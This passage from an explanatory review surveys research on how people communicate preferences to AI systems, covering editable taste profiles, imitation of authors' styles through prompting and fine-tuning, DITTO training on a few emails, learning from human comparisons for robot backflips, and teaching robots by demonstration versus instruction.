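Some participants also saw three sentences after each choice, stating what the system would infer from it. One group could keep or delete each sentence. Another could change its strength on a five-step scale from "love" to "prefer to skip". Their edits changed accuracy, compared with using the choices alone, by these amounts:

| | Films | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) | +4.5 points |
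| Change the strength | +2.6 points | +2.3 points |

The edits helped most when the system had few choices to go on. Roughly, it treats them as extra evidence:

weight = (n × c + m × e) / (n + m)

Here c is the weight estimated from the person's choices, e is the weight estimated from their edits, and n and m are the amounts of evidence behind c and e. Suppose that for humour c is 0.2 and e is 0.8. If n and m are equal, the result is 0.5. After many more choices, when n is nine times m, the result is 0.26 and the edits have little effect.

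At the end, participants compared two profiles of themselves, one based only on their choices and one that also used their edits. In both experiments, both groups preferred the profile that used their edits and rated its predictions as more accurate. This included the people who had kept or deleted sentences about films, even though their edits hadn't improved the predictions. They preferred the edited profile more strongly than either group in the dilemma experiment did.

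People evidently can endorse a description of their taste that predicts their choices no better than another one. They had approved many of the sentences in it a few minutes earlier, so it would have been odd for them to disagree. The comparison is imperfect because people judged profiles made with the experiment's original settings, which gave their edits too much weight, while the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers chose afterwards. Still, a platform that asks "Does this sound like you?" shouldn't take a yes as proof that the profile will predict the person's next choice.

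### Is text the richest signal or a lossy summary?

Cruz and colleagues call text the richest signal of preference, while Findeis and colleagues call it a lossy compression. Both can be right, because they compare text with different things. Cruz and colleagues compare it with a table in which items are only columns, so part of text's advantage comes from describing the items in words. Findeis and colleagues compare a few principles with the judgments they came from. Movva and colleagues set an even harder standard, a model given the full text of every answer and trained on people's choices.

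A person who writes their own profile can include things that their history doesn't show, such as having seen every Pixar film, whereas a constitution written from their choices can't add anything about them beyond what those choices show. The model that reads the constitution may still fill gaps with its general knowledge.

Another difference is that film profiles usually describe one person, while most of the comparison data combine many people's choices. Some of the loss may come from disagreement within the group, as with the moderators of different Reddit forums, so the loss is poor evidence that individuals can't say what they like.

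The amount of data probably explains most of the rest. Text has its clearest advantage when a system has few judgments from a person, as in the studies by Sanner, Dai and Cruz and their colleagues. Findeis and colleagues accept that a model trained on extensive data may be more accurate than their constitutions. The case for text as the richest signal is strongest if "richest" means the most information per minute of a person's time. Text's advantage is much less certain for someone who has rated films for ten years. Researchers could test this by asking such people to describe their tastes, giving the same model either the description or the ratings, and comparing how well each predicts what they think of the next fifty films they watch.

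## Writing style: instructions against sample texts

A film recommender only has to choose among existing films, but a writing assistant has to produce something its user will like. Readers often complain that its text sounds machine-written but can't say why, so they don't know what to forbid in a prompt. People often call such text "slop", and *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) investigates what they mean by the word.

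They asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and philosophers, to define slop, and sorted the answers into seven faults: thin content, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and answers to search queries. For each text, they said whether it was slop, then highlighted any passages with one of the faults.

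The editors highlighted much the same passages. Between 64% and 80% of each pair's highlights in the articles overlapped. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. The pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A measure that allows for slop being the rarer verdict gave 0.07 to 0.21. The editors seem to have noticed similar flaws but disagreed about how bad a text must be to count as slop. A list of faults can't establish that threshold for a particular reader, though a few labels from the reader might.

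All seven faults predicted the overall verdict, and irrelevance was the strongest predictor. The other faults that mattered in news were tone, thin content and incoherence, while in answers to queries they were mostly factual errors and poor structure. These links may be somewhat inflated, because an editor who had just called a text slop had a reason to look harder for faults.

Naming the faults didn't help language models much. When Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 and two other models the editors' full guide, the models caught only 8% to 12% of the texts that people had called slop. A simple statistical model did best when it used only features of sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses were nested. Its AUC was 0.64 or 0.68, depending on the method. These scores are modest, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that people react to syntax without noticing it. If so, a reader can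 correctly sense that something is wrong with a text but leave the cause out of a written list of complaints.

### Fifty authors, imitated from a prompt or from their books

People can show a model examples of the writing they want instead of listing faults. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this using the work of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

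The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate the authors in passages of up to 450 words, with three writers for each author. The writers received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style written by PhD students in English literature, and a detailed summary of what should happen in the new passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

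For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete works. They cut these books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left the original passage that everyone had to imitate out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In some comparisons they chose the better-written passage, and in others the one closer in style to the author's original. An odds ratio above 1 means that they favoured the AI:

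| | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: AI chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Other readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Other readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. If p is the chance that a reader chooses the AI passage, the published figures fit the formula

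odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

When p is 0.74, the formula gives (0.74 / 0.26)², or about 8.1. The percentages for the prompted models come from working backwards through the same formula.

Even so, fine-tuning reversed the writers' verdict on both style and quality. The writers and other readers together preferred the fine-tuned model's style for 29 of the 30 authors and its quality for 28. The other readers already thought the prompted models wrote slightly better than people. But they agreed with each other very little (kappas of 0.08 to 0.26, compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for the writers), so their average preference is a poor guide to what any one of them likes.

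Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, appear to report the same experiment with 131 lay judges, so it isn't a replication. They count majority verdicts instead of individual choices. On quality, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were prompted, and the AI passage in 62.2% when they were fine-tuned.

Lay judges mostly explained their choices by saying that a passage "flows well" or was easier to follow, which would be little use as an instruction. One complained about very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The writers gave longer reasons and pointed to specific images, syntax and the narrator's voice. But they didn't always judge by what they valued. After learning which passages were AI-generated, one writer admitted that they had been "looking primarily for just readability"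 and may have chosen the easier passage over the more original one.

### What the books added

This experiment compares models prompted with a description and 20 examples to models fine-tuned on a very large number of examples. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, fine-tuning used 583 times as much text on average. Because the prompts included both a description and examples, the experiment doesn't test written descriptions against examples.

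The comparison is also imperfect because the prompted results combine three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones come from GPT-4o and 30 authors. But the pattern also holds author by author. Fine-tuning raised the share of readers who preferred the AI's style for 29 of the 30 authors, typically by 34 percentage points. It raised the share who preferred the quality of the AI's writing for 24 authors, typically by 13 points.

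Chakrabarty and colleagues found that authors with more published text were no easier to imitate. This may be because fine-tuning works partly by removing the chatbot's own habits, which may take much less text than learning an author's. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the writers tended to reject passages that the detector rated as likely AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for no measurable share.

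Removing clichés can't explain all of the benefit of fine-tuning, since readers' preferences shifted more on style than on quality. To separate this effect from that of learning an author's style, researchers could fine-tune a model on Atwood's novels, then give it 20 passages by Haruki Murakami and ask it to imitate him. If it did nearly as well as a model trained on Murakami, most of the benefit would come from removing the chatbot's habits.

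Fine-tuning on an author's books taught the model style, but it still needed a written summary of the content. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reproduce a prompt for an imitation of Ottessa Moshfegh. The prompt's summary specifies a phone call from the gym, a newly bought television and video recorder, and a narrator who keeps rewatching footage of the September 11 attacks. No number of Moshfegh's other passages would have conveyed that the model should write this scene.

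### Training on a handful of emails

Few people have a shelf of books in the style they want, but many have a few emails they are happy with. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method called DITTO that needs fewer than ten samples. It works like this:

1. DITTO briefly fine-tunes a model on the user's samples.
2. For each task that a sample answers, the model writes several drafts of its own.
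3. DITTO treats every sample as better than every draft, which produces comparisons without any labelling by the user.
4. It trains the model on these comparisons, has it write new drafts, and repeats the process. It also treats later drafts as better than earlier ones.

Seven samples with ten drafts each give 70 comparisons in the first round alone. To learn from them, DITTO gives each text a score:

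score = α × ln(probability under the current model / probability under the model from step 1)

Here α is a constant that the developer chooses. The scores go into the same Bradley–Terry formula that researchers use for human comparisons. Suppose α is 1, and training has doubled the probability of a user's email and halved that of a draft. The scores are 0.69 and −0.69, so the formula gives an 80% chance that the email is the better text. Since DITTO assumes the email is always better, it keeps adjusting the model to push this figure towards 100%.

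Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the sample texts more probable, but DITTO also makes the model's own drafts less probable. It can therefore weaken the habits that make people complain about machine-written text, even those nobody has named. GPT-4's emails contained more stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well", than DITTO's did.

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, with seven samples from each author. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 judge which texts sounded more like the author. On average, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, while GPT-4 with the same samples in its prompt won 59% of its own.

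They then ran a test with 16 people, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting. Each person supplied four emails, which they could write from scratch or by editing GPT-4's drafts, and also wrote and refined a prompt of their own. The participants then compared emails on two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them:

| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with no guidance on style | 27.3% |
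| GPT-4 with the person's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the four sample emails | 51.6% |
| Mistral with ordinary fine-tuning on the samples | 55.5% |
| Mistral with DITTO | 68.8% |

GPT-4 did about as well with people's own prompts as with their emails. The two methods differed by six wins, with each taking part in 128 comparisons. Similarly, a paragraph about films predicts ratings about as well as five titles. Training Mistral on the samples made a bigger difference than choosing between words and samples for GPT-4's prompt, even though Mistral was a much weaker model.

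Demonstrations also worked better than asking a person to compare drafts. One of the researchers supplied four emails and made 500 comparisons between drafts from the ordinary Mistral model. Training on the comparisons worked much less well than training on the four emails with DITTO. The researchers' explanation is that none of the drafts resembled what the person wanted, so choosing the better of two conveyed little about it. This is evidence from a single person, but the reasoning is sound, because someone comparing drafts can only choose among things the model already writes, while a sample can be unlike all of them.

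DITTO assumes that a user's sample is better than every draft the model writes, which might not be true of a hurried email. Its gains slowed after about three samples. The trained models also got worse at other work, and sometimes answered requests for programs with "I have no idea how to write code". Shaikh and colleagues fixed this by switching off the added training when the models did unrelated tasks.

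### Better instructions or better examples?

Many people can't train a model but can change its prompt. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared two ways of doing this automatically, by rewording the instruction and by choosing better examples. They used reasoning tasks with right answers, such as tracking who ends up dancing with whom after several swaps. A program tried many instructions or many sets of three examples, and kept whatever gave the most right answers on a set of practice questions. These are the average scores of Google's PaLM 2 on separate test questions:

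| | No examples | Three random examples | Best three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 60.3% | 66.9% | 72.9% |
| Best reworded instruction | 68.1% | 70.8% | 77.3% |

Choosing good examples helped more than rewording the instruction, and doing both worked best. This was true even when the researchers split a fixed number of trials between the two. Some of the best instructions contained examples that the program had copied from practice questions. In one task, removing those examples reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 71%.

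The gaps were smaller for a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It scored 75.1% with neither improvement, 80.4% with the best instruction, 83.3% with the best examples and 85.0% with both. Putting every available example into its prompt worked less well than choosing three good ones.

These results don't carry over directly to style. A program can count right answers, but a person would have to judge every attempt at imitating their emails. The examples were also the model's own answers, so they conveyed a useful procedure rather than anyone's taste. But more samples don't always help with style either. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts in prompts for imitating authors and got the best results with five.

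### Tests on newer models

As models get better at following instructions, they might need examples less. There is some evidence of this for reasoning. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that worked examples written by people significantly hinder models that specialise in reasoning. These models can already produce good steps of their own, and someone else's steps interfere. Style is different because a model can't work out from general knowledge how one particular person writes.

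In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. Each model read three of a person's reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. One version of the prompt had minimal instructions, and the other added detailed guidance on style and an instruction not to copy.

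Gupta and Ishihara measured success with a program that turns a text into numbers representing its style and calculates the distance between texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was less than 0.26 from the person's reviews.

Gemini succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude 2.5%, and the other four between 0% and 1.5%. The detailed guidance changed the average distance by less than 0.02 for five of the models and made the sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, clearly worse. So the detailed guidance did not make up for having only three samples. But it apparently came from a standard template, and a careful description of one reviewer's habits might have helped more.

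The program may also be stricter than a human reader, since it can detect habits that no reader would notice, and models released since January may do better. Still, other recent work suggests the same. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) notes that a few examples are often not enough for a model to extract a style, and cites a small specialised model that beat GPT-4 at imitating individual users. Gupta and Ishihara summarise *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) as finding that models imitated people better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts.

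### What else a model copies from the samples

Gemini's lead in the test of Amazon reviews came largely from copying. In each version of the test, about 700 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 exact matches when they compared the reviewers' own reviews with each other. One reviewer had wondered why they hadn't thought of a certain brand before buying a Proctor-Silex. Gemini copied the sentence almost word for word but replaced the Proctor-Silex with an "off-brand torture device".

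Telling Gemini not to copy made little difference. The same instruction cut Grok's exact matches from 38 to 2, but Grok's reviews also moved further from the reviewers' styles. The longer prompt changed other things too, so the ban on copying may not have caused that shift. It is a plausible cause, though, because repeating favourite phrases is part of how people write. Apart from Gemini, the models generally reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did.

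People therefore only sometimes want a model to copy their samples, and the samples alone can't show when. Suppose someone gives a model three emails they like. All three are short, include an apology for a late reply and end with "Cheers". The person may want the brevity and the sign-off but not the apologies, and the emails are equally consistent with many other rules. Adding emails without apologies would help, if the person realises that the apologies are a problem. Gupta and Ishihara found that most models imitated a person better when the person's samples were similar in style, so the extra emails should differ in subject and occasion but not in style. It would be quicker to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to apologise only when the reply is late.

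## Backflips and household robots: what demonstrations and comparisons leave undecided

Someone who wants a certain kind of email can write a sample, but nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a robot with one leg and no arms, because no human body moves that way. It's also hard to write a formula that rewards only good backflips. Most people can still watch two attempts and tell which is closer to a good backflip.

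Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, relied on such judgments to train a one-legged robot in a computer simulation. Their method works like this:

1. The robot moves, clumsily at first, and a program cuts its movements into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. They can also answer that the clips are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
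3. A neural network gives each moment of a clip a score. The program adjusts the network until the clips' total scores fit the person's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. A standard training method changes how the robot moves so that it earns a higher score.
5. The program takes new clips from the new movements, and the cycle repeats.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is a video rather than a measurement. They also tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a correct score, which they hid from the system. About 700 comparisons trained the robots nearly as well as the correct score did.

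The contractors also had written instructions: they read one or two sentences about the goal before comparing any clips. For a robot called Ant, the researchers asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Apparently because of this advice, Ant learned better from their choices than from those of a program that always picked the clip with the higher correct score.

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training instead of throughout. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so rallies went on endlessly. The early clips presumably showed no such rallies, so nobody had a chance to reject them.

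### Demonstrations that fit several rules

Examples can rule out only what conflicts with them. Suppose a robot arm carries plates across a table with a glass on it, and its owner guides it by hand to show it how. A program scores each path from 0 to 10 on speed, meaning how soon the plates arrive, and on distance from the glass:

score = w₁ × speed + w₂ × distance

There is clutter around the glass, so paths that stay further away are also faster. The owner always guides the arm along the far edge. Here are the scores under three pairs of weights (w₁, w₂):

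| Path | Speed | Distance | Only speed matters (1, 0) | Only distance matters (0, 1) | Both matter equally (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the glass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Through the middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Along the far edge (demonstrated) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| New shortcut | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| New detour | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

On the first three paths, speed and distance are equal, so the score is (w₁ + w₂) × speed. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore give the same scores. The owner may care only about speed, only about the glass, or about both, and more demonstrations on this table wouldn't show which.

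One day the glass is somewhere else and there are only two ways across, a shortcut close to the glass and a long detour. Different weights now lead to different preferences. Someone who cares only about speed wants the shortcut, someone who cares only about the glass wants the detour, and someone who cares equally about both has no preference.

One sentence settles the matter: "Take as long as you like, but keep away from the glass." One comparison can settle it too, if the owner sees the shortcut next to the detour and can answer "equally good". Comparing two of the old paths wouldn't help, because all three pairs of weights predict the same answer. Even comparing the shortcut with the detour doesn't give the exact weights, because an owner with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would also pick the shortcut, by 6.6 to 5.4.

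The owner could also have given a better demonstration by moving slowly along the far edge when nothing was in the way. People do something similar when they mean to teach. *Showing versus Doing* compares people who simply did a task, moving across coloured tiles, with people who were showing a learner how to do it. Those who were showing visited a greater variety of safe tiles and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were only doing the task. But the owner would first have to notice that speed and distance always go together in the demonstrations, and people rarely check their own examples for coincidences.

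### How much one answer can settle

A choice between two clips has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. At best, it eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses about what the person wants. Twenty choices can therefore separate at most 2²⁰, or about a million, hypotheses.

Suppose a taste depends on ten features, and each can matter not at all, a little, a fair amount or a lot. That already gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Twenty comparisons could identify the right one only if every question split the remaining combinations exactly in half and the person never made a mistake.

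OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a summary of the backflip experiment, counts the 900 comparisons as "900 bits of feedback", which is an upper limit. If a system can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, the answer adds only about 0.29 bits on average. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three scoring networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks' predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random.

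The instruction "Keep away from the glass" can convey more than a single comparison can because the reader supplies most of the information. The reader already knows what a glass is, that it breaks, and that the robot arm's elbow can knock it over as easily as its hand. A program couldn't use the sentence if it had only two columns of numbers and nothing to indicate which one was about the glass.

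### Teaching people by showing or telling

In a 2023 follow-up, also called *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues used human learners to test how much language depends on this shared background. They paired each teacher with a learner to play a game with eight kinds of object, which were pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Each kind was worth plus or minus one point. Only the teacher could see the points, and only the learner could collect objects.

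Each pair played ten rounds. In each round the learner collected objects for eight seconds, and then the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

In the first experiment, 208 pairs finished the game. Some had a simple rule, such as "blue is good", and others a more complicated one, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Language worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. The published regression implies that a learner's odds of getting a value right were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the most complicated.

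People who learned from demonstrations also tended to infer a rule that was too simple, although the evidence for this was weaker. If a teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, the learner might conclude that all triangles were good and nothing else was. As with the robot arm, several rules fitted what the learners had seen, and they seem to have chosen a simple one.

In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were worth points but not their colour, shape or fill. Those who taught by chat could only send messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which are no help in the next round. Even with the simplest rules, their learners scored lower than people who learned from demonstrations. Hiding the features made little difference to teachers who demonstrated, because most of them just collected as many points as they could. Three-quarters of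 all demonstrations earned the highest possible score.

A teacher who can't see the features is much like someone with a tacit preference, who knows which items are good but not why. The experiment suggests that such a person should give examples, while someone who knows the rule should state it. But the researchers invented the rules, and each consisted of features with everyday names, which is seldom true of a taste in prose. The learners also couldn't ask questions.

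For intermediate rules, teachers found it easy to demonstrate, but learners found the demonstrations hard to interpret. When both people could see the features, both found language easy. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports simulations with artificial agents that fit the main result, with demonstration working better for easy tasks and language for difficult ones.

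### Asking about what a demonstration left out

If a person's demonstrations leave something undecided, a system can follow up with comparisons about exactly that. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built such a system in *Asking Smarter Questions*. In their example, someone teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee reliably keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to a person.

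The system sorts the features of a path into those the teacher controlled, those the teacher neglected, and those irrelevant to the task, such as distance from an apple. It estimates the first two groups from the variation in the demonstrations, and a language model picks out the third. The system then corrects its starting assumptions, or prior, by keeping what it learned about the laptop, discarding what it seemed to learn about the person, and assuming that the apple hardly matters. The most informative comparison is now between two paths that differ in how close they come to the person. The system can also display a message naming the neglected feature and asking the teacher to focus on it.

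Twelve people tried the corrected and uncorrected priors, each with and without the message. For each of the four combinations, they answered ten comparisons about a task where the neglected feature was the laptop and ten about a task where it was the person. Merker and colleagues then measured the quality of the paths the system would choose.

The corrected prior and the message each improved the paths (p < 0.001 for both). Using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). This makes sense because a question about the right feature is more useful when the person answering knows which feature it's about. The message also made the comparisons easier to answer.

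The researchers told these twelve people what to aim for, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, so the participants were not expressing their own tastes. The researchers also told the system which feature had been neglected instead of letting it work that out. The study therefore shows that targeted questions can recover a known goal, but not that the system can find what people leave out when they teach it their own tastes.

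The message also has a drawback. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, adding the message to every question helped at first, but the results later got worse. The system had learned a lot about distance from the person but nothing about how to weigh it against distance from the laptop.

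Answering comparisons took much less physical effort than giving further demonstrations by moving the robot's arm. People who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group of 12 who gave demonstrations in an earlier study rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower for comparisons, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference could be due to chance.

### What people leave out of instructions

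People also leave things out when they write instructions. In Xu and Wu's *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (2026), 50 people watched videos of 15 tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting a tableful of objects into two bins, and wrote down how they would ask another person to do each one.

The 750 instructions less than doubled in length as the tasks grew, from an average of 9.1 words for one step to 15.8 for three or more. Xu and Wu checked how many of the necessary actions, objects and destinations each instruction covered. For one-step tasks, people mentioned 95% of these details in some form and stated 89% outright. For tasks with three or more steps, they mentioned 74% but stated only 27% outright. They also stopped describing the steps one by one.

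People could easily have listed every mug and plate, but another person doesn't need the list, so most of this is not a failure to put something into words. "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" also covers a yellow plate that turns up later, which a list would not.

Robots cope less well with such instructions. Xu and Wu tested models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, using 120 simulated tasks. A language model wrote the instructions, each of which left out particular details. These are the results for the best of three robot models when the instructions still described each step separately:

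| What the instruction leaves open | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.0% |
| Exactly which object or place, though the scene makes it clear | 35.2% |
| The action, because it gives only the desired result | 33.5% |
| The objects and destinations | 26.9% |
| The result itself, because it gives only a general wish | 22.8% |

Describing several objects together, as people usually do, lowered success by a further 7.6 to 10.4 percentage points on the tasks that allowed it. But even complete instructions failed most of the time. One of the other models succeeded on 8.2% of tasks when given all the steps at once, and on 19.5% when given them one at a time. So a robot's mistake is poor evidence that its owner described the task badly.

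### Rules from a conversation or from examples

A household robot also needs information that the task doesn't supply, such as which drink its owner likes with a sandwich. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, tested several ways to learn such preferences. Their own method, CLIPR, has a language model ask the user questions and turn the answers into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". If its choices become unusually bad, it asks again, and it changes a rule only if the new version does at least as well on earlier choices.

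They compared CLIPR with methods that learn from ten or so examples, and with the open-ended questions that Li and colleagues had tried on news articles. The figures show how often a language model picked the option the user preferred, averaged over four models:

| What the model received | Kitchen requests | Tidying a house | Fetching items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
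| Examples with the user's choices | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| Rules summarised from such examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| The transcript of a conversation | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Rules from a conversation (CLIPR) | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

Examples did as well as CLIPR's rules for kitchen requests but didn't help with fetching items. Fetching depends on complete rankings, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite, in ten categories. Eleven examples provide about one choice per category, which probably isn't enough to reveal a ranking, whereas a person can state one in a few words.

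However, each "user" in these tests was a language model playing a person whose preferences the researchers had already written down. Such a user has no tacit preferences, so the comparison favours conversation. CLIPR could also learn from later mistakes, which the methods based on a fixed set of examples could not do.

Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people, again with a fixed set of preferences. In situations like those the questions had covered, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the conversation transcript and 61.4% for a method that learned from corrections. In less familiar situations, CLIPR and the transcript were nearly level, at 87.3% and 85.3%.

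### "Gently" and "just like this"

Drinks and bins have names, but the right amount of pressure for wiping a table doesn't. "Firmly" covers a range of pressures, and "a bit more firmly" depends on how firm the last wipe was. Much of what people know about such movements is somatic in Collins's sense, because they can make the movements with their hands even if they can't describe them.

Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, combined demonstrations with words to deal with this. They collected 30 demonstrations of a simulated arm wiping a table at five levels of pressure. Their system gives each demonstration a single number for its style and arranges the numbers so that

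difference between two style numbers ∝ difference between the two movements

The demonstrations supply a scale, and only its two extremes need a description, such as "gentle" and "firm". When someone asks for a change, a language model picks a new number on that scale. Suppose the scale runs from 0 for the gentlest wipe to 1 for the firmest, and the last wipe was 0.5. The model is instructed to move by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more", giving 0.6 to 0.7, and by 30–40% for "much more", giving 0.8 to 0.9.

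This produced more accurate pressure than training a robot directly on descriptions of the two extremes. The direct method did about as well only when the researchers described all five levels. They got similar results with a real robot arm that helped a person fold a T-shirt loosely or tightly. After repeated requests to fold "a bit more loosely than before", their system loosened the fold step by step, while the direct method soon stopped changing. But a language model wrote all the requests, and real users may be vaguer. Robledo and colleagues also tested only one quality at a time, so combining qualities, as in "firmly but slowly", remains a harder problem.

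Sometimes it's easier to show a movement with a hand than to describe it. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) studied this in 3D animation. Twelve people watched animations of doors, flocks of birds and flags, with no verbal description, and had to reproduce them. They used speech alone, speech and pointing, or speech, pointing and hand movements that showed motion and size.

Participants said they had finished in 47% of attempts with speech alone, 69% with pointing added, and 89% with every kind of input. The difference was largest for doors, which 3 of 12 people finished with speech alone and all 12 finished with every kind of input. Speech was probably less effective here because a person has to describe where the hinge is, which way the door swings, how far and how fast. The system can estimate all of this from one sweep of the hand by fitting a circle to its path.

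Showing the motion may not have made the difference. The full version also let people show size with both hands, and its lead over speech and pointing could be due to chance. The tests also didn't establish that the finished animations matched their targets more closely, so part of the difference may be that people were easier to satisfy. People also found using their hands more tiring, with a physical demand of 23.3 out of 100, compared with 2.9 for speech.

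Even with every kind of input available, participants demonstrated a motion in only 21% of their turns, and they often combined the demonstration with words. P7, for example, asked in words for a door hinged at the top, and then for it to swing outward. P7 then showed the swing with a hand movement, telling the system to make it start "like this".
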